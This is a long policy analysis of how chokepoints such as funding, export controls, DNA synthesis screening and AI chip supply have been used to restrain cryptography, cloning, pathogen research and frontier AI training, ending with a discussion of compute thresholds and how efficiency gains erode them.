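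The NSA had already missed its best opportunity when it reviewed Rivest's application for the grant that supported RSA. It returned the application without comment because the wording was so general that the reviewers "did not spot the threat". Reviewers can object to a known technique, but Rivest could hardly have described a discovery he had not yet made.

In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that publishing the results of new projects by Adleman and Rivest could seriously harm national security. He offered to discuss NSA funding instead. Adleman feared the NSA would classify his work. The NSF paid for both projects, but initially required Adleman to delay publishing any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while officials examined it. MIT objected to similar terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

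Inman had more success with the Office of Naval Research, which promised to consult the NSA about future grants. The NSA also set up its own programme of unclassified grants, and Hellman was among the first to apply. These arrangements gave the agency some influence over the field, but funders rarely explain rejections, so it is hard to know whether the arrangements prevented any important work.

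### Voluntary review of papers

Inman's senior staff had given him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for a new law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. Those who favoured doing nothing argued that a public dispute would encourage other countries to buy better encryption. Inman first tried for a law, and his lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. The Carter administration and many members of Congress wanted to loosen the Pentagon's hold over commerce and research, and the bill made no progress.

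Inman then met his critics at Berkeley. After an hour of what he called "a dialogue of the deaf", a university official asked the faculty to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger, and the discussion became more constructive. The meeting led to a study group under the American Council on Education, an association of universities. In 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. Authors who disagreed with the agency's comments could appeal to a committee of five, with three members chosen by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to follow the committee's advice.

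Davida was the group's only dissenter. He argued that the line between basic research and practical codes was unclear, and that the voluntary system might become compulsory. Hellman, who had come to believe that the NSA had a legitimate interest, voted for it.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security problems in only two, and it resolved those problems with the authors. The system was feasible because a few dozen researchers produced fewer than a hundred papers a year. But the agency worried that someone would publish a "blockbuster" discovery without showing it to the NSA first. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade and then broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied. It improved relations between the NSA and academics but hardly slowed the research.

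### Control through standards

The NSA had more influence over which methods people used than over which ones they knew about. In the 1970s it helped the National Bureau of Standards choose the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for unclassified government data that banks soon adopted too. The agency wanted IBM, which designed the cipher, to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. The bureau began work on a public-key standard in 1982 but shelved it at the NSA's request.

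Congress tried to limit this influence in 1987 by making the bureau, soon renamed NIST, responsible for civilian computer security. But NIST had few experts and a small budget, and in 1989 it signed an agreement that let the NSA examine proposed standards before the public saw them. NIST then proposed RSA as the standard for digital signatures. The NSA rejected it, presumably because RSA could also encrypt messages, and in 1994 the government adopted an NSA method that could only produce signatures.

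Companies could still ignore a federal standard if they had a good alternative. RSA was already in wide commercial use, and in 1988 the banks had persuaded the government to renew DES over the NSA's objections.

### The export rules and their key limits

American law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence from the State Department, which relied on the NSA's advice, to sell them abroad. From 1992 companies could export certain ciphers fairly easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits.

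A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try all of them in less than 13 days. The same computer would need about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

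The law did not limit the encryption that Americans could use within the United States. But selling two versions was inconvenient, so some companies sold only the weak one. Netscape offered Americans a strong version, but many used the weak one because it was easier to get.

The rules also treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook containing source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but that he needed a licence to export a disk with the same code. The distinction had a practical reason, since a buyer could run a program from the disk without first typing it in. But any competent typist could copy the code from the book onto a disk, and a scanner could do it faster.

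### The PGP investigation

In 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Others posted it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had violated the export rules, then dropped it in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

The investigation must have worried other programmers, but it did not recover the copies. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code as a book, which anyone could export. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. Unlike Netscape, Zimmermann had no overseas sales to lose, because he had given PGP away.

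### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. Companies could put a government-designed encryption chip called Clipper into telephones, and the government would keep a spare key to each chip, split between NIST and the Treasury so that neither could use it alone. At the start of each call, the chip would send that call's key in encrypted form. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the spare key and use them to decrypt the call's key.

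The administration hoped that people would choose Clipper because its cipher was much stronger than DES. Critics objected that the cipher was secret, that the stored keys would tempt thieves and officials, and that foreigners would not buy a phone that American agencies could tap. Criminals could also use a different product. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could replace the block with a false one that the receiving chip would accept. The call would still be encrypted with Clipper, but the police could not recover the key.

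AT&T built Clipper phones, but the FBI bought most of them, and the government abandoned the chip in 1996. It continued to ask companies for other systems with spare keys and lobbied its allies to do the same, but businesses had little use for a system designed to give the police immediate access to their messages. In March 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of industrialised democracies, issued guidelines that left the choice of encryption to the market and did not endorse spare keys.

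### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed an export licence, and he sued in 1995. In April 1996 a federal judge in the Northern District of California ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she held that the licensing scheme for encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because it set no deadline for decisions and gave applicants no prompt way to have a court review a refusal. The government changed the rules, and in 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the new ones, but her injunction protected only Bernstein and people who dealt with his program.

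The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the district judge's decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The majority held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive, and that the licensing rules were invalid because they gave officials unlimited discretion without adequate safeguards. It emphasised that it was not ruling that all software is expressive. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to control a computer.

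This ruling lasted less than five months, though people often cite it as the moment encryption code won constitutional protection. In the *Petition for Panel Hearing and Rehearing En Banc* by Ogden, Mueller and colleagues, government lawyers asked a larger group of the court's judges to hear the case. On 30 September Chief Judge Hug (1999) granted the rehearing and withdrew the panel's opinion, which is therefore not a precedent. The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger group never decided the appeal. The case returned to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat.

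Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley*, on 4 April 2000, the federal appeals court for his region, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back to the trial court to consider the relaxed version, noting that national security can sometimes outweigh an interest in speech. Karn had lost his constitutional claim before a judge in Washington in 1996.

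The Supreme Court never considered any of these cases. The one surviving appeal ruling requires the government to justify restrictions on source code, but it does not create an unrestricted right to export software. A licensing law with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court might survive a legal challenge.

### The relaxations of 1996 and 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department's controls on goods with both civil and military uses. For two years from January 1997, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop ways for the police to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Bernstein, showed how little security 56-bit keys offered by building a machine for about $250,000 that found one in 56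 hours, after searching a quarter of the possibilities. At that speed, the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

Congress was divided over encryption and gave neither side the law it wanted. Some members proposed to free encryption exports, while the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, wanted controls on encryption inside the United States as well.

On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department removed the most important limits on exporting encryption. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries under sanctions. People could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Some controls remain, but they no longer keep strong encryption out of ordinary software.

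### Why the controls failed

Commercial demand was probably the main reason the government gave way. In the 1970s, Inman recalled, the customers for encryption were mostly governments and drug dealers, so few voters or companies suffered when the NSA restricted it. By the late 1990s, online shops and banks needed it to protect payments, and German companies were selling products that their American competitors could not export. The American software companies had been the most effective point of control because they were few, easy to find and dependent on foreign sales. Once they turned against the rules, the government had to choose between the NSA's interests and those of a major industry.

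Even with the companies' cooperation, the government could not have kept the methods from spreading. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, as with published AI model weights, and a country can't keep an idea within its borders once it has been published. Skilled people abroad also didn't need American copies. Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, wrote a free version of the software that encrypts web traffic, and it became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the internet now uses. The NSA's history cites a March 1994 study that counted some 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries. In 2001 the United States replaced DES with a cipher designed by two Belgians, and two years later it approved that cipher for its own top secret information.

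The courts probably mattered less than campaigners claim. No court had issued a final ruling against the government when it announced in September 1999 that it would relax the rules. But the risk of losing *Bernstein* gave officials another reason to settle the matter, and the First Amendment had limited their options since 1977. Stanford's lawyer doubted that a prosecution for giving a talk would survive in court, and Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the amendment would have made Inman's proposed law difficult to apply to speech. The Dutch government had fewer such constraints when it required an export licence for a bird flu paper in 2012.

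### Was the delay worth it?

The NSA first wanted to keep the new methods out of public view. After that failed, it could still try to delay their use, and the export rules did this fairly well. Most people don't look for encryption software, but they will use encryption built into a browser or an email program. The rules kept encryption weak in those products, which left much traffic readable for years after PGP was available to anyone who wanted it.

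Inman later said that foreign countries had adopted the new cryptography much more slowly than he expected, for lack of demand, so it damaged intelligence less than he had feared. The export rules may also have slowed adoption by making strong encryption harder to buy in a convenient form. Or the NSA may have overestimated the danger from the start, in which case the delay achieved less than it seemed to.

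The harm from the export rules outlasted the rules themselves. Programmers in the 1990s had built weak "export" modes into the software that secures web connections, and many servers still supported them long after they were needed. In March 2015 researchers described FREAK, an attack in which someone who could intercept a connection could trick a browser and a server into using an old 512-bit RSA key. By then, breaking such a key with rented computers cost about $100. Roughly a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's own. Two months later another group reported Logjam, a similar attack on export-grade versions of the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented.

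By 2014 Inman had changed his mind. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that, if he could choose again, he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could provide encryption to protect companies and the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm weak civilian security can do.

Outsiders can't fully judge the benefits, because most of what the NSA learned from weakly encrypted messages is still secret. A National Research Council panel had better access because 13 of its 16 members, including a former deputy director of the NSA, had security clearances. Its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), recommended that the government immediately make DES products easy to export. The panel accepted that wider use of encryption would make some police and intelligence work harder, but concluded that the country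 would still be better off.

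## What properties let a chokepoint enforce restraint?

Netscape weakened the encryption in its browser because it needed American export licences to sell abroad, but the same licensing rules did not stop PGP, which Phil Zimmermann was giving away. Whether a chokepoint can restrain a person or company therefore depends on what they need and who can withhold it.

The cases in cloning, pathogen research and cryptography suggest eight properties that make a chokepoint effective:

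1. The work cannot proceed without the input.
2. Few parties control it.
3. The controller can see how people use it.
4. The controller can withhold it from one user without harming others.
5. The controller can tell dangerous use from ordinary use.
6. The controller's authority reaches the researcher.
7. The controller wants to refuse.
8. The advantage lasts.

No real chokepoint has all eight, and a bad enough failure on one can cancel the rest.

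### What the researcher needs, and who holds it

Nobody can produce a cloned child without an egg and a woman to carry the pregnancy. Research cloning was easier to replace, because most researchers only wanted stem cells and could soon make them from skin cells.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), describes a systematic search for inputs that are hard to replace. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wrote the paper. With research partners, they assessed more than 200 possible chokepoints for biological attacks, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Specialised laboratory animals, for example, matter for only some pathogens, and hobbyists already make their own version of a standard growth medium. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic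 DNA, although IFP considers stocks of live pathogens a comparably important chokepoint.

In the United Kingdom, a single authority licenses every laboratory that works on human embryos. By contrast, IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, and up to five times as many that make shorter pieces. IFP still calls the market concentrated, because about 70% of the companies making gene-length DNA are in the United States, China and the European Union. A few laws could therefore cover most of the industry, but they would do little to stop a buyer who needs only one careless company.

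### Seeing the use and refusing the user

A company that receives a DNA order learns who the customer is and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about the buyer's purpose. Benchtop synthesisers remove this advantage by letting users make DNA without ordering it. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* found that American rules from 2023 and 2024 placed only limited requirements on these machines.

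For whoever controls a chokepoint, watching its users can be as useful as refusing them access. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, distinguish two ways that states exploit the hubs of international networks. The "panopticon effect" lets a state gather information, and the "chokepoint effect" lets it deny access. The law and security site Lawfare illustrates both with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies used information from SWIFT to target organisations that funded terrorists. In 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. Watching and denying access can conflict, because a controller who expels someone may no longer learn what they are doing. American funders face this problem when they withdraw from a foreign laboratory.

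One property that helps a chokepoint enforce restraint is "excludability", the ability to shut out particular users. A DNA company can refuse one customer and still serve others, but the NSA could not restrict encryption this way, because the export rules also weakened the software that ordinary shoppers used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which uses the term, contrasts computer hardware, which only one person can use at full capacity at a time, with published data and algorithms, which people can keep copying after the original is gone.

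Their example is RSA, an encryption algorithm that they say the American government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. The attempt was weaker than this suggests, since the warning letter came from an NSA employee acting on his own.

Dangerous use is easiest to tell from ordinary use when the law can specify a single act. British law forbids anyone to place a cloned embryo in a woman, which clinic staff are very unlikely to do by accident. American funders have found gain-of-function research much harder to identify, as the dispute over their 2025 suspensions showed.

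Arms control has also run into the difficulty of telling military technology from civilian technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles. They never managed to ban anti-satellite weapons, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it.

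Inspectors can sometimes determine what a machine is for, but they may see other secrets while inspecting it. Governments let inspectors into nuclear plants partly because nuclear work is fairly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. They have been less willing to let rivals examine satellites, which have many commercial and military uses. A chokepoint that depends on close inspection is therefore harder to use when the technology is widespread in the economy and the armed forces.

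Sastry and colleagues add that regulators can easily measure computing power. Measurement helps with enforcement, as it did with the 14-day limit on embryos, but a measurable limit can still miss the danger. Officials could check in seconds whether an exported product used a 40-bit key, but they couldn't tell from the key length whether the user was a bank or a spy.

### Authority and willingness

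Neither British embryo law nor the authority of the US Food and Drug Administration extends beyond national borders. In *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), the Stanford law professor Greely reports that Clonaid moved its operations to the Bahamas after the agency stopped the company's work in West Virginia. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a network for coercion only if it has suitable domestic institutions and effective jurisdiction over the network's central hubs.

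Access to a large market can extend a country's influence. IFP mentions a German DNA supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. No American order required the firm to do this, so the influence lasts only as long as customers want the grants.

Regulators often have an incentive to refuse approval. Korzekwa observes that people blame a regulator who approves something that goes badly, give little credit for approvals that go well, and seldom complain about good things that never got permission. A DNA company, by contrast, has little incentive to screen its customers. IFP explains that the public gets most of the benefit of screening, that investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker, and that there is no known case of a bioweapon made with synthetic DNA. Screening is getting cheaper, but it is still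 an expense that brings the company almost nothing. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $1.18 with AI assistance and $14.04 with a human reviewer, while a typical gene order costs $70 to $210.

The law can change that incentive. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when it should impose liability on people who were not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might have prevented the misconduct. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A DNA company liable for what its customers did would have a strong reason to turn away suspicious orders, though it might also turn away many honest ones.

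### How long the advantage lasts

Cloning techniques have changed since Dolly, but a cloned human embryo still needs a woman to carry it. DNA suppliers are a less durable chokepoint. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that screening gene-length orders is no longer sufficient by itself because there are new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces. They are pursuing screening for shorter pieces, but they accept that synthesis screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped, even though their organisation, Sentinel Bio, has championed it.

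A limit can also help to preserve itself by keeping a technology expensive. Until about 1970, nuclear power stations were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then reduced construction and small-scale experiments, and Korzekwa argues that this slowed the learning that would have made the technology cheaper and safer. High costs in turn discouraged new construction. Human cloning may have stagnated similarly, although companies that clone pets and livestock say their methods keep improving.

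### Alternative suppliers and compulsory approvals

The number of gatekeepers matters less than whether an applicant needs approval from all of them or only one. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume that each gatekeeper decides independently.

Suppose a dangerous applicant can try five suppliers, each of which refuses such requests 90% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so an applicant who keeps trying succeeds 41% of the time. Now suppose the applicant needs three compulsory approvals, and each body refuses only 60% of the time. The chance of passing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. To do as well, each of the five suppliers would have to refuse about 98.7% of dangerous requests.

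Shared records of refusals change the first figure because suppliers no longer decide independently. If every supplier honours the first one's refusals, only the 10% whom the first supplier accepts get through. If the other four each refuse 99% of the people the first one refused, about 13.5% get through. IFP reports early efforts to build a clearinghouse that would let the industry compare orders placed with different companies. The drawback is that if one company wrongly refuses an honest scientist, all the others may do the same.

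Fear of being caught also helps. If half the applicants give up or are stopped by the police after each refusal, five unconnected suppliers let about 18% through. Adding more suppliers of the same quality barely raises that figure, because few applicants get far enough to try them. This is roughly why IFP thinks screening can work without covering every company.

But that argument holds only if buyers don't know which companies screen, since otherwise they would go straight to one that doesn't. IFP compares DNA screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. It says thefts fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, where thieves could not tell which cars carried one, although fewer than 2% did. IFP therefore warns against publishing lists of companies that screen. But researchers whom the November 2026 policy requires to buy from certified suppliers need to know who those suppliers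 are.

Sentinel Bio's staff also worked with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande on a fuller model. In it, a buyer may be deterred, find a company that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or fail and try again. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% had almost no effect, but gains came quickly above 50 to 60%. IFP therefore aims for more than 80%. These results depend on the probabilities the modellers chose, so they are better evidence for the curve's general shape than for any particular target.

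Compulsory approvals, by contrast, are weaker when the decisions are linked. If the second and third bodies accept the first one's judgement, 40% of dangerous applicants pass, instead of the 6.4% who would pass three independent reviews. He Jiankui benefited from this kind of reliance when one forged form served as proof of approval elsewhere. Extra approvals also block more honest researchers. If each of three bodies independently makes the mistake of refusing 10% of sound projects, 27% fail to get approval.

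Extra checks also help little if the people responsible for them don't have time to do them properly. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) warns that American rules on synthetic DNA could overburden institutions with few resources and produce oversight that only looks thorough.

### The six levers compared

The ratings below are judgements about how each lever has usually worked, and most would vary by country and rule. The last three rows give the observed outcome in each field.

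| | Funding | Publication | Ethics review | Supply | Licensing | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work needs it | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Nothing to withhold |
| Few control it | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Use is visible | Partly | Too late | Partly | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Refusal can be selective | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Danger is recognisable | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | For births, yes |
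| Authority reaches the researcher | If funded | If seeking credit | If they apply | If they buy | Within the country | Within the country |
| Controller wants to refuse | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Advantage lasts | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| **Cloning and embryo editing** | Moved embryo work to private money | Refused He's paper after the births | Failed to stop He | Egg shortage delayed research cloning | No known illegal cloning in the UK | No verified clone; cause uncertain |
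| **Pathogens** | Delayed perhaps ten projects from 2014 | Delayed two flu papers by months | Allowed Fouchier's project | Patchy screening; effect unknown | Covers private holders of listed pathogens; effect unknown | Bans smallpox synthesis; effect unknown |
| **Cryptography** | Little known effect | Hardly slowed research | Not used | Clipper chip found few buyers | Delayed strong encryption in ordinary software | Two disputed secrecy orders withdrawn |

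Licensing has the best record, mainly because of British embryo research. British licensing is partly a ban with exceptions, and it would be much weaker without the criminal law behind it. Export licences for encryption had similar legal force, but encryption was a worse target because it was easy to copy and most of its uses were harmless.

Publication has the worst record, because a journal's refusal comes after the experiment.

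### Does the norm deserve the credit?

A sceptic might say that chokepoints succeed only where few people want to break the limit or most researchers already accept it, so they get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway. Britain's embryo regulator has never faced a determined cloner, and the controls on encryption failed once businesses and the public wanted encryption.

Greely offers the best evidence for this view. In 2020 he knew of nobody trying to clone a baby or even announcing plans to. Several people had announced such plans in the early 2000s, and the laws had changed little since then, so they can't easily explain why the announcements stopped. Greely also doubted that demand had vanished. There were still grieving parents and self-absorbed billionaires, and he did not believe that experts had persuaded the public that a clone would never be an exact copy. He called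 it "a real mystery". If he is right, nobody can confidently credit the levers, weak demand or the norm.

The lever's effect is easier to see in other cases. The ban on federal money, rather than a shared moral objection, explains why James Thomson kept his work on human embryos apart from his federally funded projects. Export rules shaped American software companies' products for most of a decade, even though the companies never accepted the limits on encryption and had customers waiting. Both restrictions had an effect without agreement and despite demand, although the funding ban moved the work and the export rules delayed it.

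Norms can also fail when nobody enforces them. He Jiankui's confidants, for example, raised their objections only with him. Korzekwa describes another case in climate science, where a taboo on research into cooling the planet artificially held until the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

People often enforce a norm through levers such as funding, publication and formal rules. After news of the gene-edited babies broke, Greely (2019) urged colleagues to shun He Jiankui, journals to reject his papers and funders to abandon him. Editors and funders would do this only if they shared the norm, but without their power over publication and money, their disapproval would have had little effect on him. Korzekwa likewise finds that norms constrain technology most when they support enforceable rules. A company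 that built a nuclear plant in defiance of safety standards would be disgraced, and the rules define what counts as defiance. In such cases it makes little sense to ask how much of the restraint comes from the norm and how much from the lever.

The sceptic is still right about the hardest cases, because no lever in the three fields has permanently stopped work that many capable people wanted to do and thought legitimate. The 2026 ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research may be a new test. Microbiologists object to its breadth and some have projects on hold, but the ban is too recent to show whether they will give up the work or find other funding.

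## Is computing power a stronger chokepoint than reagents and laboratory equipment?

Computing power is a stronger chokepoint for the largest AI projects than reagents and laboratory equipment are for biology. Very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines used to manufacture them, and a data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. Restricting compute is much less useful for keeping an existing capability from spreading, because developers need less of it each year to match an earlier model, and anyone who has a model's weights can use it without training it.

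### From lithography machines to data centres

Making an AI chip starts with lithography, which uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use it, as International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) notes. According to DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026), a Turkish report, ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025 and should make about 65 in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned €4.1 billion from 17 machines, or about €240 million each. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that the company expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, so even a rich new buyer would have to wait.

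The machines go to a few chip factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, had 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its share of AI chips is even higher. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) claimed that "every leading AI chip" runs through TSMC's factories. The main exception is China's Huawei, which relies largely on SMIC. AI chips also need fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

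Nvidia designs most AI chips. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put its share of data-centre graphics processors, the type most developers use, at over 90%. That figure leaves out the chips that cloud companies design for themselves. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Google's own chips had the capacity of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by then. Its *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

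Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of that data centre's successor.

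### What a large training run needs

Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 39,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, but Sastry and colleagues assume that it achieves 30% of that, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the site would use about 55 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of American homes.

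Sastry and colleagues wrote that renting this much compute would cost "no less than \$100 million". That seems to be their estimate for GPT-4, which needed a fifth as many operations. At their assumed price of \$5.60 per chip per hour, the full run would cost about \$520 million. Some developers now have far larger clusters. Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, could perform almost 8 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 100 days.

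The argument from concentration is limited because a government could restrict the supply of new chips very effectively and still leave enough in use for several developers to train large models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is enormous by a university's standards, but the 39,000 chips it would use are only 0.2% of the world's stock. Chinese companies' 5% share would be enough, on paper, for about 25 such runs at once, although those chips belong to many owners who use them for other things.

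### Chips, DNA and laboratory equipment compared

| | AI chips | Synthetic DNA | Ordinary laboratory equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work need it? | Yes, in bulk, for frontier training | Yes, for most engineered pathogens | Researchers can often substitute something else |
| How many makers? | One for EUV machines; TSMC makes most advanced chips | About 200 for gene-length DNA | Many |
| What does a relevant purchase cost? | Hundreds of millions of dollars | \$70 to \$210 for a typical gene | Varies widely |
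| What can the supplier see? | Who is buying, and how much | Who is buying, and the exact sequence | Who is buying |
| How long does it last? | Several years, for any number of models | One project, in most cases | Often many years |
| Can someone use it from abroad? | Yes, by renting it over the internet | Only after delivery | Only after delivery |
| Does the supplier want to refuse? | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
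| What can spread without it? | Model weights | A living pathogen | A living pathogen |

Chips are strongest as a chokepoint because few companies make them and the purchases are large. No careless small supplier can replace TSMC. An order for 39,000 chips is large and deliberate, while a dangerous DNA order may be small and inexpensive.

DNA orders are easier to monitor than data centres, because an order reveals the sequence, while a satellite image of a data centre shows only a large building with a lot of cooling. Sastry and colleagues add that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer. Even a visible cluster may have nothing to do with frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.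 Much of the rest probably ran smaller companies' models, or the systems that select the advertisements and videos people see online.

A reagent supplier also gets more than one chance to refuse a sale. A biologist whose experiment fails usually has to order more DNA, while a company that has bought chips can reuse them for years without asking anyone. The world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old. If all sales stopped, AI companies would lose their planned growth but keep the chips they already had.

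Benchtop DNA synthesisers have the same weakness, which the American policy of November 2026 tries to correct with built-in screening. Sastry and colleagues discuss similar controls for chips. One is a digital licence that a regulator would renew periodically, without which the chip would slow down or stop. Another would let a chip communicate quickly only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could combine thousands of them into a training cluster. A third would require several parties to sign a large job before it could start, much as some nuclear weapons need two people to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call all of this "highly speculative" and warn that hackers could abuse a remote off switch. None of these controls would affect chips already installed without them.

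Both chokepoints are strongest before anyone has succeeded in making the pathogen or model. Someone who has built a working pathogen can grow more of it without buying its genome again, and someone who has trained a model can copy the weights. Running stolen or published weights still takes chips, but far fewer than training did. Restricting compute then limits how many copies people can run, and how fast, but can't reliably stop a small group from running one.

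### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold imposes legal duties on developers according to the size of their training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, also used 10²⁶, but set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model can be dangerous with little compute. Sastry and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, needed fewer than 10²³ operations.

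The threshold does not itself stop anyone from obtaining computing power. Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate the compute before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Training most language models takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones.

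Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds as "one tool among many", to use alongside tests of what a model can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal analysis, suggests that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk even where no law sets a threshold. A group of influential scholars in China has also proposed thresholds, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

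### How thresholds erode

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 1/27 as much in three years, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it improves sixfold a year, the capability will need 1/216 as much, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At constant prices, the \$520 million run above would then cost about \$19 million in the first case and \$2.4 million in the second.

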